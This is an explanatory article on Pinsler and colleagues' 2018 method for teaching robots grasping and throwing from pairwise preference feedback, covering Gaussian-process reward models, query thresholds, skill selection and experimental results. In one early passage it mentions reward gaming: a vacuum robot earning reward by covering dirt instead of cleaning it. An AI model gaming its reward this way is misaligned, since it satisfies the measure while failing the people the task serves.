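# Hierarchical reinforcement learning from human trajectory preferences for robots

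## The problem: teaching a robot without a reward function

*Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is a robotics paper by Robert Pinsler, Riad Akrour, Takayuki Osa, Jan Peters and Gerhard Neumann, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Tokyo. It appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation, held in Brisbane in May 2018. The paper proposes a way for a robot to learn a task such as grasping when nobody has written a formula for success. The robot makes attempts, a person occasionally picks the better of two, and a statistical model turns those answers into a score that the robot learns to increase. The robot also learns which of several skills, such as a pinch grasp or a power grasp, suits the object in front of it. The main aim is to learn from few attempts by the robot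 and few questions to the person. In the experiments, however, all the feedback was synthetic. A program, instead of a person, generated the answers from a reward formula hidden from the learner, with some random noise added.

The method uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Pinsler (2017), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences*, the master's thesis behind the paper, explains the basic terms with a robot that has to lift an object. The state at any moment is the posture of the robot's hand and the position and orientation of the object, and an action is a set of torques at the joints. One attempt at the task is a rollout, and its full record of states and actions is a trajectory. A reward function assigns the trajectory a number, for example positive if the object left the table and negative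 if it did not. The policy is the rule that selects the robot's actions, and learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the average reward.

### Why a grasp reward is hard to write

A reward for "lifted" or "not lifted" is easy to program, but it is the same whether the robot holds a mug firmly or is about to drop it. Robotics researchers have therefore built finer measures of grasp quality. A popular one, called epsilon, is the strongest push or twist that a grasp can withstand in its weakest direction. Calculating it requires knowing exactly where the fingers touch the object, which in practice means working in simulation.

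A grasp that scores well on such a measure may still do badly on a real robot. In *Human-Guided Grasp Measures Improve Grasp Robustness on Physical Robot*, Balasubramanian, Xu and colleagues compared two sets of grasps on the same arm and three-fingered hand. Seven volunteers produced one set by physically moving the robot into position around everyday objects, and a simulation program, GraspIt!, produced the other. The robot tried each grasp five times, lifting the object and shaking it hard. The volunteers' grasps held in 91% of trials and GraspIt!'s in 77%, even though GraspIt!'s grasps had nearly twice the epsilon (0.19 against 0.10 on average). With a one-litre bottle, however, the volunteers' grasps held in only 40% of trials, against 65% for GraspIt!'s.

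Much of the difference seems to have come from wrist alignment. People held the wrist parallel or perpendicular to the object's long axis to within about 5 degrees on average, while GraspIt! was off by about 23 degrees. The GraspIt! grasps that were well aligned held 93% of the time. The researchers measured wrist alignment only because they noticed it during the sessions with volunteers.

A designer could add wrist alignment to the formula, then other missing criteria as they are discovered, but would have to weigh them against each other. Pinsler and colleagues cite a review by Roa and Suárez, who found no single measure suitable for every situation because each covers only part of what makes a grasp good. Two such parts are stability, the ability to resist disturbances, and dexterity, which leaves the fingers free to do something further with the object. The right balance between them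 depends on what the grasp is for.

Elaborate reward formulas also invite unwanted solutions. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) reports a milder case on a real robot hand, using a deliberately naive reward for reaching a certain total force at the fingertips. The robot learned to pick up a weighted cardboard box, reliably in two trials out of three, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The researchers found that requirement hard to express in terms of forces, though a person watching could easily have pointed out the problem.

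### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

If people can recognise a good grasp, there are several ways to teach a robot using that knowledge. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain a set of human demonstrations. Pinsler and colleagues reject it because people need training to give good demonstrations, and because human and robot hands are built differently, so a person's own grasp does not carry over to the robot.

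This objection is weaker for grasping than for fast movements. In a study by Balasubramanian and colleagues, volunteers avoided the difference between human and robot hands by steering the robot's hand instead of using their own. After five minutes of practice, they discarded fewer than 5% of their grasps. For fast movements, Daniel and colleagues give the example of throwing a basketball, which is hard to demonstrate on a robot arm. Pinsler and colleagues still use some demonstrations, since their grasping experiment starts from twelve hand-set grasps for each grasp type, but they don't derive the reward from them.

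Scoring takes less effort from the teacher, who only has to watch a rollout and rate it. Pinsler and colleagues object that raters are prone to anchoring, giving too much weight to what they saw first, and to drift, changing their standards as the session goes on. Different people also use the same scale differently. Preference queries, in which the person picks the better of two trajectories, avoid most of these problems because the person applies the same standard to both at the same moment. Pinsler and colleagues also cite a study by Cakmak and Thomaz as evidence that people prefer giving comparisons when teaching robots.

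Daniel and colleagues agree that people are better at comparing than at rating, but they chose scores because a comparison yields only one bit of information. They cite a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies in one respect, or about three to fifteen distinguishable levels. A score can also show how much better one attempt was than another, not just which was better.

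The disagreement is about whether the extra information in a score is reliable enough to be worth having. Wirth and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2018 paper, consider this unclear. The 2018 experiments cannot settle the question, because the feedback came from a program, which is not subject to anchoring or drift, and no version of the method was tested with scores. The paper's case for comparisons rests on earlier studies of people.

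### Two costs that move separately

A robot that learns from a person needs rollouts, which take robot time and wear out the hardware, and answers, which take the person's time and patience. Sample efficiency means needing few rollouts, and feedback efficiency means needing few answers.

A method that needs few ratings from a human expert can still need many rollouts on the robot. In the real-robot trials of Daniel and colleagues, each of the three trials took 150 rollouts. The expert rated 6 outcomes in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, where a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find a different grasp. Each rating also takes some robot time, because the robot repeats a rollout to show it to the expert. Pinsler and colleagues argue that earlier methods of learning from preferences, including the 2017 deep-learning method of Paul Christiano and colleagues,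 all need too many rollouts for a physical robot, even though some of them limit the number of questions they ask.

### Choosing a whole movement at once

One standard way to reduce the number of rollouts is to give the robot fewer things to learn. The robot can learn a handful of numbers, called motion parameters, that fix the entire movement, while a ready-made controller sets the torque at every instant. The grasping task of Pinsler and colleagues has ten motion parameters, which describe where the palm should be just before and during the grasp, and how it should be turned.

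The best movement depends on the situation, which enters as the context: what the robot is told about the task before it acts, such as a place to grasp or a target to hit. In contextual policy search, the robot observes a context s, draws motion parameters ω from a policy π(ω|s), and carries out the movement. After a batch of rollouts the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards parameters that earned more. The quantity to maximise is

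J(π) = ∫∫ R(s, ω) π(ω|s) μ(s) dω ds,

where μ(s) describes how often each context comes up and R(s, ω) is the expected reward for using parameters ω in context s. It has to be an expectation because the same parameters can lead to different trajectories: an object may slip one time and not the next.

Without a reward formula, R has to come from a model fitted to human feedback. The methods discussed here use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar values. The rate at which that similarity fades with distance is either set by the user or estimated from the data.

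Suppose a robot is learning where along its handle to grip a hammer. Before any data, the model predicts a reward of 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. The robot then grips at 10 cm and receives a reward of exactly 1. The similarity between two grip points a distance d apart is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), with ℓ = 2 cm. After this grip, the predicted reward at any other point is k, where d is its distance from 10 cm, and the standard deviation is √(1 − k²). At 11 cm the model predicts 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47, and at 12 cm it predicts 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At 16 cm the prediction is still almost 0 with a standard deviation of almost 1, because the grip at 10 cm provides very little information about points that far away.

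The uncertainty is useful because it shows where another rollout or another question would be informative. However, a Gaussian process of this common kind gives very little information far from its data. This hardly matters for a hammer handle, since a few grips cover the whole length, but it matters a good deal when the input is a list of eight or ten numbers, because a new point is close to an old one only if all the numbers are close.

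### Two earlier designs

The 2018 paper combines two existing designs, which differ in what they use as the input to the reward model.

In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) taught a robot to hand a water bottle to a person. The context was the speed of the person's hand. Seven motion parameters covered the stiffness of the arm, the release of the fingers, and the distances at which the robot began and stopped tracking the hand. After a handover, the person either scored it from 1 to 10 or compared it with another. A Gaussian process then estimated the reward directly from the motion parameters and the context.

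All eight numbers are available before the robot moves, so the model can estimate the reward for handovers that never took place. Kupcsik and colleagues updated the policy on a large set of these imagined handovers, without further robot time. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the average reward rose from about 6.8 to about 8. Those figures came from the reward model itself, and the study involved one object and a small number of people, so they are only a rough indication of progress.

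This design requires a lot of feedback. A grid with only three settings for each of eight inputs has 6,561 points, and each answer improves the model only in a small neighbourhood. Kupcsik and colleagues collected feedback on 40 real handovers before they trusted the model enough for a first policy update, and on ten more for each later update. Pinsler and colleagues consider this requirement excessive and attribute it to the poor extrapolation of Gaussian processes.

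Daniel and colleagues used the result of the movement instead. A hand-written function reduces each trajectory to an outcome, a short list of numbers, which is the reward model's only input. In their grasping experiment, the policy controlled 15 finger joints, but the outcome consisted of the forces at the fingertips. An expert rated grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000, but only when the model was sufficiently uncertain. Because the model used forces rather than joint angles, it also worked for a new object. Using the reward model trained on the cardboard box, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle without any new ratings.

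In the journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) report a direct test of the choice of input on a simulated five-jointed arm. They compared their method with Bayesian optimisation, a search technique that here modelled reward as a function of the motion parameters. After 50 ratings, their method was significantly ahead, and Bayesian optimisation had not reached a good solution. This supports learning from outcomes, but not cleanly, because the two methods also searched for good movements in different ways. In addition, Bayesian optimisation needs a rating for every rollout and their method does not, so the same number of ratings allowed their method many more rollouts.

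The design falls short on that last point because a model of outcomes cannot value a movement until the robot has made it. It therefore has no equivalent of the imagined handovers of Kupcsik and colleagues. Daniel and colleagues say that the robot does not know which motion parameters would produce a given outcome, and that learning to predict this would usually take far more rollouts. They also worked with a single type of grasp, so their robot never had to choose between skills before acting.

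Each design thus avoids the other's drawback. Pinsler and colleagues needed a way to ask people about outcomes, where a few answers provide a lot of information, and still predict a movement's reward from its parameters, without first learning a model of how the robot and the object behave.

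## How comparisons become rewards, and when the robot asks

Pinsler and colleagues solve this problem with two kinds of reward model. The outcome reward model, trained on the person's answers, scores the result of a rollout. Each option (a skill the robot can choose) also has its own context-parameter reward model, which predicts a movement's score before the robot makes it. These models are trained on the outcome reward model's scores, so the person never has to judge motion parameters.

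### Scoring outcomes from comparisons

The person never gives a number, so the outcome reward model has to infer rewards from choices. It treats the person's reward for an outcome o as an unknown function R(o). Each time the person judges an outcome, the model assumes, they perceive R(o) plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They choose v over u if v seems better at that moment. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2 σ, so

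P(v preferred to u) = Φ((R(v) − R(u)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published a law of comparative judgement in 1927. If σ = 1 and v is better by 1, the person chooses v with probability 0.76. The probability is 0.5 if the two are equally good and 0.98 if v is better by 3. The model therefore expects some contradictory answers, mostly about outcomes of similar quality.

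The paper takes its version of the model from *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005), which combines Thurstone's formula with a Gaussian process. An answer about two throws of a ball therefore also gives information about other throws that ended similarly.

Fitting the model means finding rewards that explain the answers without straying further than necessary from its initial prediction of 0. If r is the list of rewards for the outcomes seen so far, the computer minimises

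−Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r,

where zₖ is the scaled reward gap for the k-th answer, (R(v) − R(u)) / (√2 σ), and K is the matrix of similarities between outcomes. The first term penalises rewards that contradict the answers. The second penalises rewards that are large or that differ sharply between similar outcomes. Chu and Ghahramani proved that this problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

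The model must also estimate how uncertain these rewards are. Their exact distribution is not normal and has no convenient formula, so the paper uses a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting rewards. Its spread depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the rewards move away from those values. Suppose two outcomes are so different that neither provides information about the other, each starts with an expected reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ = 1. After one answer, the best-fitting rewards are about +0.36 for the winner and −0.36 for the loser. The model then gives only a 65% probability that the person would make the same choice again.

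The Laplace approximation is fast, which is why Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) also use it in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, but they note that a slower method, expectation propagation, is more accurate. The rewards also have no natural zero, so adding 5 to all of them would not change any predicted answer. This is harmless here because the robot only needs to know which movements are better.

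### Turning scores into predictions

The two kinds of model work together as follows.

1. In context s, the robot draws motion parameters ω for the chosen option and performs the rollout.
2. The hand-written function reduces the trajectory to an outcome o.
3. If a question seems worthwhile, the person compares o with the outcome of the previous rollout, and the answer becomes training data for the outcome reward model.
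4. The outcome reward model gives o a score, R̄(o), which is its mean prediction. It does this whether or not the robot asked a question.
5. The robot stores s, ω, o and the score. The context-parameter reward model for that option then learns to predict the score from s and ω.

The fourth step lets the robot learn from unlabelled rollouts. After a few answers show that a near miss is better than a wide one, the outcome reward model can score every later throw from where the ball lands. Each score adds a training example linking joint angles and speeds to a reward, without another answer from the person. The outcome reward model also pools answers from all the options, so comparing a throw from the left with a throw from the right improves the scores for both.

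The context-parameter reward models are ordinary Gaussian processes. If x stands for the context and motion parameters together, the similarity between two inputs is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)),

where σ_f² sets the overall scale and the diagonal matrix M sets how quickly similarity fades along each input. The paper and the thesis both print this formula without the minus sign, but similarity would then grow with distance. Chu and Ghahramani include it. The models also allow for noise in the scores.

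This arrangement passes on only the mean score, so a score based on many answers counts the same in training as one that is little more than a guess. Early mistakes in the outcome reward model can therefore lead the robot to try the wrong movements.

### When a question is worth asking

After each rollout, the robot estimates how much an answer would change the outcome reward model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and increases as they move apart. Since the robot does not yet know the answer, it works out the update for both possible answers and weights each by its predicted probability. It asks if

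P(v preferred to u) · KL(model after "v" ‖ current model) + P(u preferred to v) · KL(model after "u" ‖ current model) > λ.

The designer sets the threshold λ, and a higher value means fewer questions.

For example, suppose that σ = 1 and the model's estimate of the reward gap between two outcomes is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. Both answers are equally likely, and either would shift the estimated gap by about 3 in favour of the winner and reduce the standard deviation to about 2.6. Treating the updated estimate as normal gives an expected change of about 0.42 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the robot asks if λ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. If the initial standard deviation is 1, the expected change is only about 0.12 nats, and the robot does not ask at either setting. The estimate already makes a large gap unlikely, and the person's random errors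 would obscure much of what remains to be learned. The Laplace approximation gives somewhat lower figures, 0.34 and 0.11, but the same decisions.

The paper also reports that the robot asks about ten questions at λ = 0.9, which is puzzling because a robot that calculated the expected gain exactly would never ask one at that setting. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) show in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that the expected gain from a question equals the mutual information between the answer and the unknown function. The gain therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty in the answer, which for a two-way choice is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

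There are three possible explanations, and neither the paper nor the thesis says which is right:

- The Laplace approximation can overstate the gain when the model is extremely uncertain. In the example above, a standard deviation of 100 would give 0.84 nats, and a still larger one would pass 0.9.
- The software may have used base-2 logarithms, which would raise the limit to 1. The KL formula in the thesis, however, is the one for natural logarithms.
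- Some queries may have been made outside the rule, for instance to initialise the model.

Until this is resolved, λ is best read as a dial for asking more or less often, not as an exact amount of information.

According to Pinsler, the rule is also based only on how informative an answer would be about the reward model, whereas the one Daniel and colleagues used for ratings was based on how informative it would be about the policy. With the newer rule, the robot could ask a person to compare two bad throws that it would never repeat.

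The pair compared is always the latest rollout and the one before it, so the robot does not choose which outcomes to compare either. Pinsler considered comparing each rollout with the best so far, but there is no single best rollout when the options and contexts vary. Comparing two arbitrary rollouts would require replaying old ones, which he thought was feasible.

Choosing which pairs to show can help the model learn more from the same number of questions. Bıyık and colleagues had ten people teach a physical robot a version of mini-golf. They used a similar Gaussian process and selected the most informative pairs. After 15 questions, the model predicted an average of 74% of each person's other answers, compared with 62% when the pairs were random. People rated the resulting shots 6.9 out of 9, compared with 5.1 for random pairs.

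### The ball-throwing experiment

Pinsler and colleagues tested the two-model design on a simulated three-joint arm that had to throw a ball at a target on a hilly landscape. The context was the target's horizontal position, between 2 and 10. The robot had two options, throwing from a base at −4, to the left of the landscape, or from one at 16, to the right. Six motion parameters set the angle and speed of each joint at release. The outcome consisted of the distance by which the ball missed the target (Δp) and the ball's speed at release (v₀).

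The hidden reward was

R = −Δp − c₁v₀² + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The speed term stands for the energy of the throw, so it usually pays to throw from the nearer side. To produce an answer, a program calculated this reward for two successive rollouts, added an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each, and preferred the higher total.

These errors have exactly the form that the outcome reward model assumes, so the test is easier than learning from a person would be. Pinsler and colleagues call for experiments with human teachers, whose errors may not follow a normal distribution. The errors were not small, however, since the program preferred a throw that was better by 0.2 only 56% of the time.

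The main experiment had four trials of 500 rollouts. Each trial began with 25 random rollouts, in which the left option received only targets on the left half and the right option only targets on the right half. This gave the robot some initial guidance about which option suited which target. It updated its policies every 5 rollouts and its reward models every 50.

The average reward reached about 1.9 after 175 rollouts and 2.1 after 500, when the robot was choosing the right option 97% of the time. Without the outcome reward model, the robot had to learn the context-parameter reward models directly from preferences, much as in Kupcsik and colleagues' method. It chose the right option only 75% of the time, and its rewards were lower and varied more between trials. This is the most important comparison in the experiment, though it is based on only four trials.

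A second baseline kept the outcome reward model but could throw only from the left. It also did worse, but this is weak evidence about the learning method. Pinsler points out in the thesis that this baseline's best possible reward is lower because it has to throw hard to reach targets on the far side.

The thesis also compares the learned outcome rewards with the hidden formula. After 100 rollouts, the two had a similar shape but differed in scale and in curvature at very low and very high speeds. Pinsler argues that this does little harm, because the robot rarely throws at those speeds.

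A separate experiment varied λ, with four trials of 200 rollouts. At λ = 0.3, the robot asked about 60 questions and the average reward reached about 2.05. At λ = 0.9, it asked about 10 and the average reward reached 1.85. At λ = 0.5, it asked fewer questions than at 0.3 and did about as well. In every case, the robot asked less often as the outcome reward model improved.

The robot chose the right side most reliably at λ = 0.9, even though it asked the fewest questions with that setting. At λ = 0.3, it still chose the wrong side about 10% of the time after 150 rollouts. Pinsler suggests that at λ = 0.9 the outcome reward model had learned to favour low-energy throws but not to estimate accuracy well. This would let the robot pick the nearer side but not learn to hit the target.

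The results show that the robot can learn this task with few answers, but not that the rule picks good moments to ask, because no version of the robot asked the same number of questions at random times.

### The hand-written outcome

The hidden reward depends on the same two numbers that make up the outcome, the distance from the target and the speed at release. The designer had therefore given the outcome reward model the relevant features, and it only had to learn that smaller values of both are better and how to balance them. The version without this model had to learn what mattered from seven numbers (the context and six motion parameters), none of which directly gives the distance or the speed. It performed poorly because it lacked these features as well as a second model. A fairer test would have given the outcome reward model some irrelevant features or left out a relevant one. The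 grasping task partly does this, since its hidden reward also counts finger contacts, which the outcome omits.

If the model leaves out something the person cares about, it cannot learn that preference, however many questions the robot asks. Suppose a person dislikes high, looping throws. Two throws with the same miss distance and release speed get the same score, however different their arcs, so the model can only treat the person's consistent preference as random error. The robot would not ask about such a pair, because under the model their rewards are certain to be equal.

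Pinsler and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write the function by hand, and present this as a trade-off for needing far fewer answers. The trade-off is reasonable when naming the relevant quantities is much easier than writing a formula that balances them, which is often but not always the case. Among their own examples of outcomes, how far a grasped object moved is easy to measure, but how natural the grasp looked is not. For tasks where the function is hard to write, they propose learning the outcome representation from the trajectories without human labels. They did not test this, and the features that best summarise how trajectories differ may not be the ones people care about.

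Another approach is to learn features from the preferences themselves. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, did this in a driving simulation with 15 licensed drivers. They kept four hand-written features, such as staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and added a fifth, which a small neural network learned from each driver's answers. The extra feature improved predictions of later answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. But the network used 70 answers per driver for training and another 30 to select the best version, more than the ball-throwing robot needed for its whole task at λ = 0.3.

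The problem remains open. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still assumes that the robot starts with a set of candidate features, which may be hand-written, learned or suggested by a language model. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) revises the features using corrections that people give in words. This could suit the looping throws, since a person could say that the arc is too high.

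## How the robot chooses a skill and improves it

Once the robot can score a rollout and predict the score of a new one, Pinsler and colleagues use two levels of policies to decide what to try next and how to change the robot's movements. Before each rollout, an upper-level policy picks an option and a context. The lower-level policy for that option then draws the motion parameters.

### One decision per rollout

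With several options to choose from, the complete policy is a mixture:

π(ω|s) = Σₖ πᵤ(k|s) πₖ(ω|s),

where πᵤ is the upper-level policy and πₖ is the lower-level policy for option k. Each lower-level policy is a normal distribution, which can describe variations on one way of moving but not two quite different ways. A pinch grasp and a power grasp of the same mug put the palm in different places. A single normal distribution fitted to both would centre on a position in between, which might work for neither.

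The upper level also picks the context because most objects can be grasped in several places. The robot first observes a global context, such as the whole object. A function supplied by the designer turns this into a list of local contexts, such as possible positions for the thumb and index finger. With three grasp types and ten candidate places for each, the upper level would choose among 30 combinations. In the ball-throwing task, the target's position is the only context, so the upper level chooses only between left and right.

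In the 2018 method, the upper level makes one decision per rollout. In many other hierarchies, the upper level sets a subgoal, such as a doorway in a maze, the lower level acts for a fixed number of steps to reach it, and the upper level then sets the next one. The upper level therefore makes many decisions per rollout and has to learn which sequences of subgoals lead to the final goal. A single decision is much easier to learn from a few hundred rollouts, but the robot cannot learn to open a cupboard and then take out a cup unless a designer combines both steps into one movement.

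Osa, Peters and Neumann introduced the basic design in *Experiments with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Grasping Policies* (2016). They judged the finished grasps by epsilon, the measure of resistance to pushes and twists. Pinsler and colleagues replaced epsilon with the outcome reward model.

### Choosing between a good option and an uncertain one

For each combination of a context s and an option k, the upper level calculates

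score(s, k) = average of [μ(s, ω) + √β σ(s, ω)],

where μ is the reward predicted by the option's context-parameter reward model and σ is the standard deviation of that prediction. The average is over motion parameters drawn from the option's current lower-level policy, so the score reflects how the robot would perform the skill now. These draws take computing time but no robot time. The robot then uses the combination with the highest score.

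The first term favours combinations that should do well, and the second favours those whose predicted performance is uncertain. Without the second term, the robot might never retry an option that did badly in its first few rollouts.

The number β sets how much uncertainty counts. In the thesis, Pinsler uses β = 2 log(N)/Nₖ, where N is the total number of rollouts and Nₖ is the number that used option k. Suppose the robot has made 100 rollouts:

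| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts so far | 80 | 20 |
| Predicted reward | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| √β | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Score | 1.57 | 1.61 |

The robot tries B, although A has the higher predicted reward. If B's prediction and standard deviation stayed the same, five more rollouts with B would bring its score just below A's. The number of rollouts matters because the robot refits its reward models only every 36 or 50 rollouts, depending on the task, so the standard deviations don't reflect new data between refits.

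Theoretical work on scores of this kind recommends values of β that limit how much reward is lost through exploration. Pinsler departs from these values partly because the theory assumes that rewards do not change, whereas here an option improves as its lower-level policy learns. He also wanted the robot to try all the options about equally often at the start. He chose this formula because it worked well in practice, so the theoretical guarantees do not automatically apply.

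### Learning from the better rollouts

The lower-level policies learn through contextual relative entropy policy search (REPS), which shifts a policy towards movements that earned high rewards but limits how much the policy can change in one update. A large change could be unsafe on a real robot, and the data provide little information about movements far from those already tried. Daniel, Neumann and colleagues in the Darmstadt group had earlier developed a version for hierarchies in *Hierarchical Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2016).

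If q(s, ω) describes the contexts and motion parameters in past rollouts, REPS looks for a new distribution p(s, ω) that maximises

∫∫ p(s, ω) R(s, ω) ds dω, subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε.

The designer chooses ε, and a larger value allows bigger changes. A further constraint keeps the average features of the contexts the same, since the learner should not improve its results by assuming that easier contexts will come up. The solution gives each past rollout a weight proportional to

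exp((R − V(s))/η).

Here V(s) is a baseline for the context s, and the algorithm calculates V and η from the data and ε. The baseline makes rollouts in easy and hard contexts comparable. For example, a reward of 1 where the baseline is 0 counts as much as a reward of 2 where the baseline is 1.

Suppose three rollouts earned rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with V = 0 and η = 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights correspond to a limit ε of about 0.27 nats. Raising the limit to about 0.66 nats would reduce η to 0.5 and give the best rollout a weight of 0.87.

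The new policy is a normal distribution fitted to the weighted rollouts. If the robot gripped a hammer at 8, 10 and 14 cm in the three rollouts, the weighting would move the average grip from 10.7 cm to about 9.0 cm. In the full method, this average also varies with the context.

Fitting the spread of the distribution is harder. With ten motion parameters, the covariance matrix has 55 separate entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few rollouts. The policy may then become too narrow and stop exploring before it has found a good movement. Pinsler therefore blends the new covariance matrix with the old one to limit how much the policy narrows. The method allows more narrowing when the weight is spread more evenly across rollouts.

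The exponential weights can also favour risky movements, as the thesis points out, because each weight depends on the reward from a single rollout. Suppose one movement always earns 1, while another earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, but with V = 0 and η = 1 the risky movement receives about 54% more weight on average.

### One grasp from start to finish

In the grasping task, the robot starts with a point cloud, a set of points on the object's surface. It finds candidate places to grasp by matching shapes, a method taken from Osa and colleagues. For each grasp type, it stores small surface patches that the fingers touched in successful grasps. It takes a random part of the new object's point cloud and uses the iterative closest points algorithm to shift and rotate each stored patch until it fits that part as closely as possible. The best match marks a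 candidate place. The robot repeats this to build a list of candidates, each described by 12 numbers that give the position and surface direction for the thumb and index finger.

The upper level then scores every candidate for every grasp type. For this task, the score includes an extra term based on the shape-matching error, which guides the choice before the reward models have learned anything. In both the paper and the thesis, this term is a positive multiple of the error. Taken literally, that would favour poor matches, so presumably either the sign is a mistake or the error is defined as negative.

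Next, the lower-level policy for the chosen grasp type draws ten motion parameters. The thesis version redraws them if the arm cannot reach the position or would hit the object in an undesirable way. The hand moves into place, the fingers close in a pattern fixed for that grasp type, and the arm lifts. The outcome is how far the object moved horizontally and vertically, and how much it turned.

If the robot asks for a comparison, the answer changes the outcome reward model, and through it both levels of the policy:

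- **Lower level:** The outcome reward model's scores for real rollouts determine the REPS weights, and so which movements become more likely.
- **Upper level:** The same scores train the context-parameter reward models, whose predictions determine which grasp type and place the robot tries next.

The predictions therefore save robot time mainly by helping the upper level choose a skill. The lower-level policies learn from real rollouts, whereas Kupcsik and colleagues also used predictions to train their policy on imagined handovers.

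### Six objects, then twenty

Pinsler and colleagues tested grasping only in simulation, with a seven-jointed KUKA arm and a five-fingered hand. The robot could choose a pinch grasp, a power grasp or a medium wrap, and began with 12 demonstrations of each. The program based its answers on a hidden reward that increased with the number of finger contacts, with a bonus for lifting the object and a penalty for turning it.

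The first experiment used six objects, two for each grasp type, all of which had appeared in the demonstrations. Averaged over three runs, the success rate rose from 58% to 89% over 250 rollouts. The robot updated each lower-level policy after every 12 rollouts with its grasp type, which comes to about seven updates per policy if it used all three types equally often.

The choice of grasp type, by contrast, was correct 97% of the time at the start, fell to 70% during learning and recovered to 94%. "Correct" means the type demonstrated on that object, although some objects could be grasped in more than one way. Pinsler explains that the reward models initially predicted values close to zero, so the robot relied on shape matching, which worked very well for known objects. The early grasps were also similar in quality, so comparing them revealed little. Exploration later produced more varied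 outcomes that the models could learn from.

The higher success rate therefore came from better movements, not from better choices of grasp type. After 250 rollouts, the learned upper level was still slightly less accurate than shape matching had been at the start. A robot that chose grasp types by shape matching alone and used REPS to improve its movements might have done just as well.

The researchers did not test this or any other baseline on the grasping task, so the contributions of the outcome reward model and the hierarchy are unknown. They also do not report how many questions the robot asked during grasping, so the only evidence of feedback efficiency comes from the ball-throwing task.

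The thesis describes a second experiment with 20 objects similar in shape to those in the demonstrations. The success rate started at 50%, fell to about 25% after 50 rollouts and reached only 53% after 500. Pinsler concludes that learning was too slow for data-efficient grasping. The conference paper, submitted a month after the thesis, does not include this experiment.

The larger number of objects may not have been the only cause, because the point clouds were also less helpful. In the six-object experiment, they came from the edges of the object models, which left out some flat areas unsuitable for grasping. That method fails for books and boxes, so for the larger set Pinsler switched to points spread evenly over the whole surface.

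Pinsler also identifies several possible weaknesses in the method:

- **Smoothness:** The Gaussian processes assume that reward changes smoothly, but a tiny change in a grasp can make the difference between lifting an object and dropping it. He suggests adding two similarity functions together, one for whether the object was lifted and one for smaller differences in quality.
- **Separate models:** Each grasp type has its own context-parameter reward model, so what the robot learns about predicting one type does not help with another.
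- **Choice of comparisons:** Pairs other than successive rollouts might be more informative. If the 20 objects appeared in random order, 95% of these comparisons would involve two different objects.
- **The simulated teacher:** A good hidden reward for grasping proved hard to write, which is the very problem that learning from preferences was meant to avoid. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the program's answers.

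He did not test these explanations separately. However, the basic hierarchy can work with new objects. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning of multiple grasping strategies with human instructions* (Osa, Peters and Neumann, 2018) reports that a related system, which also started from human demonstrations, grasped previously unseen objects with high accuracy. It handled both rigid and deformable objects. This makes the hierarchy a less likely cause, though the two systems differ in too many ways to identify the actual cause.

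### Later work on preferences in hierarchies

Later researchers have used preferences to train hierarchies that set subgoals. In these systems, a subgoal that is out of reach early in training may become easy as the lower level improves, so old records of how well each subgoal worked become misleading. This is a more serious form of the problem of changing rewards, which led Pinsler to adjust β.

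Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024) address this with a system called *PIPER*. It learns a reward model from comparisons between sequences of subgoals and uses that model to replace the outdated rewards in the upper level's records. A program supplies the preferences by choosing the sequence in which the robot spent more time at the goal. Early attempts rarely reach the goal, so the program also compares sequences as if the goal had been a place the robot did reach. A further term favours subgoals that the lower level can currently achieve. PIPER succeeded more than half the time on difficult simulated tasks where most of the other methods made little progress.

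A second system, DIPPER, works without the reward model. Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*. Direct preference optimization adjusts the upper-level policy directly, making the subgoals in preferred sequences more likely and those in rejected sequences less likely. A program again supplies the preferences, in much the same way as in PIPER, although the robot also receives one human demonstration for each of the harder tasks. DIPPER outperformed earlier methods on these tasks by up to 40%, but three of them beat it on a simpler maze.

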